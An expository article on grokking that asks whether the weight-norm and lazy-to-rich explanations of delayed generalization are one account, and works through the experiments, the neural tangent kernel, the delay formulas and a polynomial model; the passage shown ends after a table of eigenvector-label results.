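# Are the lazy-to-rich and weight-norm explanations of grokking the same explanation?

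## Grokking, weight norm and laziness: the concepts and the question

Grokking is a delay in neural network training. The network fits its training data early but gives correct answers on new data only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps. Researchers disagree about what happens in between. One explanation is that the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start too large and have to shrink. Another is that the features the network computes from its inputs stay almost fixed at first, and useful ones form late. Large starting weights can produce both conditions at once, so it is hard to tell whether these are two explanations or one explanation stated in different terms.

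### The delay

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, with about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. The simplest of these tasks is modular addition. The network receives symbols for two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 96, and must produce the remainder of x + y after division by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. The table has 9,409 entries, of which a random part is used for training and the rest for testing. The symbols are arbitrary, so nothing in them indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6, and a network that has only memorized the training entries has no basis for predicting the others.

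The best-known curves in the paper come from a similar task, division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. (Leaving zero aside, this is the same task as subtraction modulo 96, because the symbols are arbitrary.) Training accuracy reaches nearly 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stays close to chance until about step 100,000 and gets close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rises from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then falls again. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the training and test curves rise more or less together.

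Measuring the delay requires a rule for when memorization and grokking have each occurred. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, date memorization to the step when training accuracy first reaches 99%, and grokking to the step when test accuracy first reaches 90%. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, prefer to track the loss. Training minimizes the loss, not accuracy, and on regression tasks accuracy depends on how much error the experimenter chooses to count as correct.

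### Weight norm, weight decay and two ways of scaling

The weight norm ‖w‖ of a network is the Euclidean length of the vector w containing all its weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The norm alone doesn't determine which layers hold the large weights or which direction w points. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), the main statement of the weight-norm account, treats any property of the network as a function of both the length and the direction of w.

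Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights towards zero during training. In the common optimizer AdamW, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, in addition to making the update that reduces the loss. Power and colleagues found weight decay the most effective aid they tried. It more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most of the alternatives. However, they left it out of the division run with the famous delay, to show how late generalization can begin. They also found that decay towards the *initial* weights, instead of towards zero, helped, though less, and took this to mean that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

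Experimenters can also change scale before training starts, and they have two ways of doing so. The initialization scale c multiplies a standard set of random starting weights, so that c = 2 doubles the starting norm. The output multiplier a is a fixed number placed in front of the network's output, and it leaves the weights alone. (Liu and colleagues write α for c, while Kumar and colleagues write α for a, a trap for anyone reading the papers side by side.)

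Kumar and colleagues train the function a[f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)], where a is the multiplier, f the network, x an input, w the weights and w₀ their starting values. Subtracting f(w₀, x) makes the output start at zero whatever the value of a. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that without this subtraction training did not converge when a was far above 1. Kumar and colleagues also divide the learning rate by a², because a scales both the gradient and the change in output that each weight update produces. Without that correction, a change in the delay could simply reflect faster or slower training.

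### Lazy and rich training

For weights close to w₀, a first-order expansion approximates the output of any smooth network:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the initial weights w₀. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it may be a complicated function of the input x. The derivatives act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output.

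This approximation holds for every network during the first few steps of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network and its linear approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops.

The usual way to detect laziness is through the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For two inputs x and x′ it is

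K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′)

The NTK, K(x, x′), measures how much a correction at x′ carries over to x. Suppose the network takes a gradient step with learning rate η on the single example x′, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output there. The weights change by −ηg∇f(w, x′), so the output at another input x changes by about −ηgK(x, x′). If K never changes during training, the network behaves like a classical kernel method, and with squared error it ends at the kernel regression solution for its initial NTK. Its performance on new data then depends on how well that initial kernel suits the task, a property called kernel-target alignment.

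In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the NTK changes substantially, and the features change with it. But the NTK can also change simply because the weights shrink. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives the kernel explicitly for a two-layer linear network, where each term contains a product of one layer's weight matrix with itself. Halving every weight therefore shrinks the NTK to a quarter of its size but leaves its relative similarities unchanged, so a mere rescaling of the kernel should not count as feature learning. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) use a measure that avoids this problem. They track how similar a hidden layer's responses are across training examples, after dividing out their overall size. They also record which hidden units are active on which inputs.

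The choice of regime can greatly affect generalization even when both regimes fit the training data perfectly. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a model that can be analysed exactly. The model predicts a number from d inputs, of which only r matter, and each of its coefficients is a difference of two squared weights. If the weights start very large, which is the lazy case, training reaches the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which uses all the inputs. If the weights start very small, training reaches the fitting solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which uses only a few. The solution reached from small weights generalizes well with on the order of r log d examples, whereas the lazy solution needs on the order of d.

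However, lazy networks sometimes generalize better than networks that learn features. Geiger and colleagues trained on ordinary image datasets and found that fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks did better when they learned features. Laziness at the start therefore cannot explain grokking on its own, and the initial features must also be poorly suited to the task.

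### How to make a network lazy

Chizat and colleagues give a criterion that puts the various routes to laziness on one footing. For squared error, training is lazy when

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance from the network's initial outputs to the targets y. Df is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f is their curvature, the rate at which those slopes change as the weights move. A small κ means that the network can reach its targets before its slopes, which are its features, have altered appreciably. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary: training can be lazy even where κ is large.)

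Kumar and colleagues list four ways of bringing a network closer to this condition. The easiest to follow is an output multiplier a, which multiplies both slope and curvature by a. Because κ depends on the square of the slope, it falls as 1/a, provided the initial output is zero or stays bounded. Shrinking the targets changes the other factor in κ. If the output starts at zero, that factor is the size of y, so targets ten times smaller make κ ten times smaller. Large initial weights have the same effect. In homogeneous networks, whose output grows as a fixed power of the weight scale c, raising c lowers κ much as raising a does, again if the initial output stays bounded.

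The remaining route to lazy training is great width. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, but this depends on how the network scales each unit's contribution. In the two-layer networks that Chizat and colleagues analyse, with m hidden units, dividing the sum of the units' outputs by √m leads to lazy training as m grows, and dividing it by m does not. Geiger and colleagues found the same interplay between width and scaling in experiments on images of clothing, where they varied the multiplier a over eleven orders of magnitude. The boundary between the regimes was at a value of a proportional to 1/√width, and the rescaled error curves of networks of different widths coincided when plotted against a × √width. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues more generally that wide networks which train stably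 and use all their layers have one remaining degree of freedom, a "richness scale" that runs from lazy training to full feature learning. On that view, the size of the initial weights is one of several settings that move a network along the scale.

The balance of weights between layers also affects whether training is lazy or rich. *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a small model exactly in terms of δ, which measures the initial imbalance between its layers. When δ is large and positive, the NTK hardly changes. When δ is zero, the NTK changes throughout training. When δ is large and negative, the rich regime arrives late, and the NTK changes dramatically as the learned function turns towards its target. The total norm does not measure this imbalance, so two networks can have the same norm and still train in different regimes.

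### What "one account" can mean

Liu and colleagues explain grokking by weight norm. They argue that generalizing solutions lie near a particular norm, the critical norm, and that grokking is the slow decrease from a larger norm to this one. Kumar and colleagues argue that the network first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones afterwards. They also claim that their account includes the weight-norm account, because starting norm matters for grokking through large weights making a network lazy.

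Later papers have not agreed on this reading. Truong and colleagues describe the lazy-to-rich account as related to the weight-norm one, and *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) lists the two separately. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats them as complementary, with the lazy-to-rich transition determining whether a network groks and the norm determining how long it takes. The disagreement is partly about the facts, but it also arises because "they are one account" can mean three different things, and one could be true of a network while another is false. For instance, a network might start in a state that fits both descriptions and then leave that state with its norm rising.

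**The same starting condition.** On this reading, the networks whose weights are too large at the start of training are the same ones that start lazy, at least among networks that grok. To test this, one can compare two runs with identical initial weights and data but different output multipliers. If one groks and the other generalizes straight away, the starting norm alone does not distinguish networks that grok from those that don't. A defender of the claim could reasonably answer that a network with a larger multiplier can produce the same outputs from smaller weights, so the multiplier may have changed the critical norm even though the starting norm stayed the same. A network would refute the claim outright if it grokked from a lazy start without exceeding its own critical norm, or from above its critical norm without being lazy.

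If the two explanations describe the same variable during training, weight norm and laziness must change together, so that the fall in the norm *is* the departure from the lazy regime. They cannot be strictly identical, because a network has a norm at every instant, whereas laziness describes how little its neural tangent kernel (NTK) changes over a stretch of training. A run would count against the claim that they change together if the NTK changed its pattern while the norm stayed level or rose, or if the norm fell a long way while the NTK changed only in size.

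**The same cause ends the delay.** In this version of the claim, both explanations identify the same cause of the eventual generalization. Records of the norm and the features during an ordinary run can't settle whether this is true because, as Lyle and colleagues point out, causation could run in either direction. A smaller norm may help the network find a generalizing solution, or finding a generalizing solution may let weight decay reduce the norm without hurting accuracy. Both accounts could also be right about a single chain of events. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime by forcing its NTK to change. In that case, the shrinking norm would cause generalization by bringing about feature learning.

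Only interventions can provide evidence against a common cause. An experimenter can remove the shrinkage, by setting λ to zero or by rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step, and see whether generalization still arrives late and through new features. The reverse experiment holds the features fixed while the norm falls. If test accuracy still rises, generalization did not depend on feature learning. A network could also grok at whatever norm the experimenter imposes, but with a delay that varies with the norm. The norm would then affect how long the delay lasts without being what ends it. The remaining question would be which mechanism still changes the delay when the norm is held at a chosen value, which *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* investigates.

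## The weight-norm account

The case for weight norm begins with an experiment that separates the length of the weight vector from its direction. Liu and colleagues choose a norm and train the network, rescaling the weights to that norm after every step so that only their direction can change. They repeat this over a range of norms and record the training and test loss each time training settles. This gives two curves, the reduced training loss and the reduced test loss.

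The reduced training loss is L-shaped. It is high at small norms, where the network can't fit the data, then drops as the norm grows and stays close to zero. In principle it should never rise again, because one can always increase the norm by adding weights that have no effect on the output. The reduced test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm. This is the critical norm, written w_c below, and the Goldilocks zone is the shell of weight settings around it. Liu and colleagues call the combination of the two curves the LU mechanism. They regard the U as a common empirical pattern and don't claim that every task must produce it.

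A network with a weight norm above w_c can fit all its training data and still do badly on new data. The gradient of the training loss is then too small to move it to weights that generalize better.

### From the two curves to a delay

A network that starts with a weight norm well above w_c first moves to a nearby solution that fits the training data, in relatively few steps. The gradient of the training loss is almost zero there, so the network stays at that solution unless weight decay or some other regularizing effect moves it. With a little weight decay, the norm slowly shrinks, and the test loss falls only when the network reaches the Goldilocks zone.

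The length of the drift follows from how decay works. If nothing else acts on the weights, the norm shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so after time t it is

‖w(t)‖ = ‖w₀‖ e^(−λt)

Setting this equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t = ln(‖w₀‖ / w_c) / λ

One unit of t corresponds to 1/η training steps, so the delay in steps is ln(‖w₀‖ / w_c) / (ηλ). Suppose a network with η = 0.0003 has to halve its norm under decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW. With λ = 0.03, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ = 0.000009, so halving the norm takes ln 2 / 0.000009, or about 77,000 steps. With λ = 1, it takes about 2,300 steps.

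The delay is thus inversely proportional to λ but depends only weakly on the starting norm, since each doubling of ‖w₀‖ adds the same number of steps (77,000 in the first case). A network that starts below w_c should show no delay at any λ.

In practice decay rarely acts alone, because shrinking all the weights together would spoil the fit. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has three weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It trains on a single example, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example, and together they form a plane. Training first reaches the plane and then moves straight across it to (1, 1, 1), which is the point of smallest norm and also the one that adds any three numbers correctly. (The model is linear in its weights, so its NTK never changes, and the late improvement involves no feature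 learning.)

Suppose training reaches the plane at (3, 0, 0). The distance to (1, 1, 1) shrinks as e^(−λt), so the squared norm is 3 + 6e^(−2λt). The norm takes about 0.90/λ to fall from 3 to 2, whereas the formula gives ln(3/2)/λ, about 0.41/λ.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version of this two-stage path. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, as λ approaches zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay. At times of order 1/λ, they begin to drift along the set of fitting solutions in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Only the part of the decay that points along this set affects the weights, so the norm can't fall faster than e^(−λt) during the drift. The delay formula therefore gives the minimum delay if ‖w₀‖ is the norm at the moment of fitting.

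The theorem requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes classification tasks that the network can separate perfectly. Boursier and colleagues also note that the theorem concerns optimization. It shows that the norm falls but does not establish whether the test loss also falls.

### The teacher-student and MNIST experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested the mechanism on a problem they had constructed. A "teacher" network with random weights at the standard scale supplied the targets, and a "student" of the same shape was trained to reproduce them from 100 examples, with another 100 for testing. Both networks had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 tanh units and five outputs. The reduced test loss was lowest near c = 1, the standard starting norm, and the reduced training loss was near zero at that norm and above.

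They then let the norm change freely and trained students from c = 0.5 and c = 2, each with weight decay λ = 0, 0.03 and 1. A prediction counted as correct if its error was below 0.01. From c = 0.5, the student generalized quickly at all three decay strengths. From c = 2, it never generalized without decay, generalized late with λ = 0.03, and generalized much sooner with λ = 1. In a finer sweep from c = 2, the time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on λ, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

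The learning rate in these runs was 0.0003, and a student at c = 2 has to halve its norm to reach the bottom of the U, so the worked example above describes this experiment. Its 77,000 steps fit within the 100,000 for which the students trained. (The example assumes decoupled decay, whereas the paper names the optimizer for these runs simply as Adam.)

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, doesn't normally produce grokking. To induce it, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network, which had three layers, 200 units per layer and ReLU activations, fitted its training images quickly and improved on test images much later. At c = 9, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay λ for values between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts,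 perhaps because gradient descent itself has some regularizing effect. Very strong decay disrupted training.

The delay required a small training set. With more images, the Goldilocks zone widened, and even a network with large initial weights generalized with little or no delay. The zone also widened when Liu and colleagues replaced the squared error used in the main MNIST runs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They then needed c = 100 and only 200 images to get a delay, and the result was less dramatic. Test accuracy stayed at 30 to 40% for a long time before rising to about 75%.

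A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, where grokking occurs without enlarged starting weights, also followed the 1/λ rule over roughly two orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues explain why ordinary starting weights are enough by arguing that the critical norm drops as the network learns a better representation. They also report that holding the norm at a small value nearly removed the delay. One of their results is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a network predicting a property of molecules generalized late without weight decay. They attribute this to implicit regularization.

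The experiments show that starting norm and weight decay can control the delay. They are weaker evidence about why they do, because raising c also makes a network lazier.

### Why generalizing solutions might need less norm

The U-shaped curve doesn't explain why solutions that generalize should have smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making the correct logits larger. That usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm is more efficient, and training with weight decay favours it.

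On this view, grokking requires a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a more efficient generalizing circuit that it learns slowly. The memorizing circuit fits the data first. As the generalizing circuit develops, training shifts norm to it from the memorizing circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this account in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths were trainable, and generalization was delayed. When they made the generalizing table the less efficient one, the test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

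The amount of training data should determine which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so its norm must grow with the data, whereas a generalizing circuit computes the right answer for new examples without any addition. Varma and colleagues tested this in one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorize, and others on large parts of the addition table, so that they relied almost entirely on the generalizing circuit. To produce logits of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the training set grew and the generalizing networks did not, though results varied considerably between random seeds.

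Below some critical dataset size, then, memorizing should require less weight norm than generalizing, and a network that has already grokked should return to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on a small part of it. Below a threshold size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". The threshold didn't depend on λ, as expected if decay sets the speed of the change and relative efficiency sets its direction. They also trained networks on sets slightly above the threshold, looking for ones that settled between the two circuits. In at least six of 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and only partway.

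Ungrokking is good evidence that the norm a solution requires can determine where training ends, because these networks began with a working general solution and had no oversized random weights to lose. Circuit efficiency differs slightly from Liu and colleagues' account, because it compares two solutions and needs no particular critical norm. It also leaves open what causes the slow learning. Varma and colleagues accept that large initial weights could be the cause in the image and language experiments, but expect some other factor in arithmetic. They say the theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay, since grokking can occur without it, and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits.

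### The delay formula against measured norms

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tests the formula more directly by recording norms during training. It is a preprint from a small private research group in Hanoi, and its results need independent replication. The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001, using ten random seeds for each value of λ.

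The preprint works with the squared norm, which shrinks twice as fast as the norm itself. If decay acts alone, the delay in steps is the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms, before and after grokking, divided by 2ηλ. Multiplying each measured delay by λ and dividing by that logarithm should therefore always give the same number, 1/(2η) = 500. The four decay strengths at which every seed grokked gave these averages:

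| λ | Step at which test accuracy passed 99% | Log of the ratio of squared norms | Norm-adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 |

All four adjusted delays are within 25% of 500, which is reasonably close for such a simple formula. But they fall steadily as decay gets stronger, by about 30% in all, and the fall between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 is well outside the spread between seeds.

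The preprint reports that grokking came only six times sooner under tenfold decay and attributes the shortfall to a "compressed" norm ratio, but its own figures show the logarithm of the ratio rising from 1.94 to 2.28. Much of the shortfall arises because the grokking step count includes the time taken to memorize, which was longer under strong decay. The adjusted values imply that the delay after memorization fell from about 12,100 steps to about 990. This twelvefold drop is larger than the roughly 8.5-fold drop implied by the measured norms, so decay's effect on the norm does not account for all of it.

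The formula does worse when the learning rate changes. It predicts that lowering η from 0.002 to 0.0001 makes grokking take 20 times as long, but the time rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. The preprint reports a good linear fit between grokking time and 1/η, but the fitted line gives a negative time at the highest learning rate. The formula also fits modular multiplication poorly. Using the measured norms and shrinkage rates, it predicts a delay about one and a half times as long as for addition with the same modulus, but the actual delay was three and a half times as long as for addition.

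Even a perfect match would have been limited evidence for a critical norm. If a quantity shrinks at a known exponential rate, the time between any two moments can be calculated from its values at those moments, whatever happened at the second one. The preprint takes its final norm from the same runs whose delays it explains, so the formula could hold even if generalization had nothing to do with reaching that norm. The stronger test is whether different runs generalize at the same norm.

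Truong and colleagues, a group that shares several authors with the preprint, ran this test on a small network learning modular addition. With modulus 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30 to 65% of the table. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. But lowering λ to 1 raised the norm at grokking to 55, and lowering it to 0.3 raised the norm to 63. The dependence on λ was stronger in the preprint's decay sweep, where the norm after grokking fell from about 44 to 16 as λ rose from 0.1 to 1. Because the critical norm changes with the decay, it seems to reflect a balance between decay and the training loss more than a fixed property of the task, as Truong and colleagues also suggest.

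### The objection from expressive power

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, accept that initial scale and weight decay affect grokking. In their experiments on a two-layer ReLU network learning addition modulo 97, raising the initial scale factor c from 1 to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy, and so did weakening the decay. But they question whether a special range of norms can explain the effect.

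Their objection concerns homogeneous networks, such as ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose a two-layer homogeneous network gives one class a score of 2 and another a score of 1. Halving every weight divides both scores by four, to 0.5 and 0.25, and the network still chooses the first class. Rescaling the weights preserves the chosen class for every input, so any classifier the network can represent at one norm is also available at every other norm. Memorizing classifiers exist inside the Goldilocks zone and generalizing ones exist far outside it, so the norm can't matter by limiting what the network can express.

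The argument covers classification accuracy in homogeneous networks, and the MNIST network is homogeneous apart from any bias terms. It doesn't cover the teacher-student experiment, where the outputs had to match particular numbers and the network used tanh units. These units respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones, so rescaling the weights changes the shape of the function as well as its size.

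Where the objection does apply, a defender of the weight-norm account can reply that the norm may still govern which solution training reaches. This is consistent with the definition of the reduced test loss, which is the test loss of the solution the optimizer finds at each norm by minimizing only the training loss. A U-shaped curve therefore shows that training failed to find good solutions at large norms, but such solutions may still exist.

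Lyu and colleagues themselves prove a result that supports this reply. It applies to smooth homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow, with a large c, a small λ and an initial output of zero. Until shortly before time (ln c)/λ, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method using its initial NTK. Shortly after that time, its weights reach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest norm. The timing matches the formula of Liu and colleagues, with c in place of the norm ratio. While the norm is large, a tiny change in the weights' direction is enough to fit the data. As decay shrinks the norm, the same fit requires a larger change in direction, and the initial features are no longer sufficient.

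But a smaller norm does not guarantee better generalization. Lyu and colleagues trained the squared-weight model that Woodworth and colleagues had analysed on two classification tasks. In one, only 3 of 100,000 input features mattered, and the model fitted its 256 training examples early and generalized late, as in ordinary grokking. In the other, they chose a labelling rule that suited the early, kernel-like solution. The model first reached 100% test accuracy, then dropped to nearly 50% with further training under weight decay, which they call "misgrokking".

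## The lazy-to-rich account

Lyu and colleagues produced misgrokking by choosing labels that suited the network's early, kernel-like solution. Kumar and colleagues attribute ordinary grokking to the opposite case, in which the network's initial features suit the target poorly. On this account, what earlier work called the "memorizing" solution is the one a lazy network finds.

### Why a lazy network fits early and generalizes late

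While a network is lazy, its weights can change only by linear combinations of the gradients ∇f(w₀, x) at the training inputs, which span a small linear subspace of weight space.

Let K be the matrix of NTK values for every pair of training inputs, and let r be the vector of errors f − y on the training examples. With squared error and gradient flow, r changes at the rate −Kr. The component of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue γ shrinks as e^(−γt), independently of the other components. If every eigenvalue is positive, the error goes to zero for any labels, including random ones. A lazy network can therefore fit its training set without finding the rule behind it.

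If the output starts at zero, the trained network's prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y

where K(x, X) lists the NTK values between x and the training inputs. This is kernel regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities, and the similarities were fixed before training began. With limited data, kernel regression explains the labels mostly through the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If the target resembles those patterns, a few examples are enough. If it doesn't, the network fits the training labels with patterns that have little to do with the target, and its predictions elsewhere are poor.

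A badly aligned target also makes it harder for the network to stay lazy. Near the lazy limit, the squared distance the weights travel is about yᵀK⁻¹y. A part of the target with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes 100 times as much to this sum as an equally large part with eigenvalue 1. The linear approximation holds only near w₀, so Kumar and colleagues expect more feature learning on targets that are hard for the initial kernel, other things being equal. An output multiplier a shortens the distance by a factor of a, which keeps the features nearly fixed for longer.

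The weights must also keep moving after the fit, and the training loss provides no gradient when it is exactly zero. In the runs without weight decay, the weights keep moving because the lazy phase leaves some training error. The network can reduce this error by changing its features, and if the new features match the target, the test loss falls too.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking arises under three conditions:

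- The top eigenvectors of the initial NTK are misaligned with the labels. Otherwise the lazy solution would already generalize.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts lazy. Otherwise it would learn useful features straight away.

It is debatable how little the features must change in the early phase. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the final layer of each network separately from the layers below it during training on modular addition, permutations and a parity task. The representation in the lower layers improved gradually from early on, while the final layer adapted to the training examples faster. They think this contradicts the lazy-to-rich account. The result rules out a strictly fixed kernel in those networks, but delayed generalization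 only requires features to improve more slowly than the network fits its training data.

### The polynomial model

Kumar and colleagues work through the argument in a network simple enough to analyse by hand. Each input x has D coordinates, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/D. The network has N hidden units with weight vectors wᵢ, and the target depends on a single hidden direction β:

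f(w, x) = (a/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

y(x) = ½(β · x)²

Training adjusts only the vectors wᵢ, while the output weights stay fixed at 1. The number ε sets the strength of the quadratic part of each unit's response. Since the target is purely quadratic, ε also controls how well the initial NTK suits it.

Expanding φ shows that the output depends on the weights only through two averages over the hidden units:

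w̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ and M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

f(w, x) = a w̄ · x + (aε/2) xᵀMx

The mean weight vector w̄ determines the linear part of the output. The D × D matrix M measures how strongly the weight vectors point in each direction, and it determines the quadratic part. The network reproduces the target exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(aε). Every weight vector then lies along β, some pointing one way and some the other, so that they average to zero.

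A wide network starts with w̄ = 0 and M equal to the identity matrix, because random weights favour no direction. Leaving out the factor a², which the learning-rate correction cancels, its NTK is

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)²

Under this kernel, linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/D, and quadratic functions such as x₁x₂ have eigenvalue 2ε²/D². (The paper's main text has ε instead of ε², but its derivation gives the square.) With D = 100 and ε = 1, the linear eigenvalue is 50 times the quadratic one, although the target has no linear part.

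**How many samples each regime needs.** Kernel regression needs roughly 1/γ samples to learn a function with eigenvalue γ, which here means D²/(2ε²). Counting coefficients gives the same scaling. A quadratic function of 100 inputs has 5,050 coefficients, one for each product of two coordinates, and a kernel that favours no direction has to estimate all of them. (It can learn one part of the target from about D samples, but that part depends only on the length of x and carries no information about the direction of β.)

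The target has only 100 unknowns, the coordinates of β, and a network that can turn its weight vectors towards β can take advantage of this. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that feature-learning networks need on the order of D samples, although the theory assumes fresh examples at every training step. They therefore expected grokking when the number of samples lay between D and D², and found it there. They don't derive the exact sample size or the length of the delay.

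Modular addition shows a similar gap. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that, in the kernel regime, two-layer networks with quadratic units can fit the training data perfectly but can't generalize unless they train on nearly the whole addition table. If the network is wide enough, a solution that fits the training data and whose largest weight is small generalizes from a small fraction of the table. A limit on weight size therefore helps guarantee generalization in the rich regime, though the limit applies to the largest single weight and not to the Euclidean norm.

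**Where the test error comes from.** In the polynomial model, averaging the squared error over new inputs gives three terms:

E = ¼(|β|²/D − aε Tr M/D)² + (1/2D²)‖aεM − ββᵀ‖² + (a²/D)|w̄|²

Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² here is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term, which Kumar and colleagues call variance error, is zero when the weights have the right overall size. The second measures how far M is from the matrix the target needs, so it mainly reflects misalignment with β. The last is the error from any linear part of the output.

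During a run that grokked, the linear term rose first. The network was reducing its training error with linear functions of the input, which its initial kernel favours, and this raised the test loss. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with β. The misalignment and linear terms then fell, and the test loss fell with them.

The decomposition also shows what the norm can and can't do in this model. Tr M is the squared weight norm divided by N, so the variance error depends on the norm alone. It is zero when ‖w‖² = N|β|²/(aε), a value that resembles a critical norm. But suppose a network with D = 100 has exactly this norm while its weights still point equally in all directions. Its misalignment error is then 99% of what it would be if the network always output zero. (If the initial output is subtracted, as in the function introduced earlier, the changes in w̄ and M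 since the start replace w̄ and M themselves, and a perfect solution needs a *larger* norm than the initial one.)

### What changes the delay

With ε fixed, raising a lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. With small a, the delay disappeared. Very large a gave poor final results, because the network stayed close to kernel regression with its misaligned initial NTK.

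Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, and with large ε the test loss dropped almost at once. But networks with small ε finished with a lower test loss. Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that poor initial features force a network to learn good ones, while adequate features make this less necessary. When they varied a and ε together, the longest delays came from networks that were both lazy and misaligned.

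They tested the effect of training set size using 50, 120 and 500 examples. With 50, the network never generalized, and the linear part of its output stayed large. With 120, the linear part rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the linear part stayed small throughout, and the network generalized without a delay. Grokking also occurred when they trained the output weights, used targets with several hidden directions, or replaced the quadratic with higher-degree polynomials.

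The experiments that vary ε are weaker evidence for the role of alignment than the experiments that vary *a* are for the role of laziness. Changing ε also changes the hidden units, and therefore the weights that a perfect solution requires. A cleaner test would change only the target.

### Using the kernel's eigenvectors as labels

Kumar and colleagues ran such a test. To measure alignment on any task, they use

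alignment = yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²)

where K₀ is the matrix of initial NTK values and y the list of labels. If y is an eigenvector of K₀, the formula reduces to its eigenvalue divided by ‖K₀‖. An eigenvector contains one number per input, so it can serve as a list of labels, and choosing one with a smaller eigenvalue lowers the alignment by a known amount.

They kept the one-hidden-layer network and Gaussian inputs, ordered the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and used the 1st, 70th and 100th as labels:

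| Eigenvector used as labels | Initial alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | High | Training and test loss fell together |
| 70th | Intermediate | Test loss fell late: the network grokked |
| 100th | Low | The network did not generalize |

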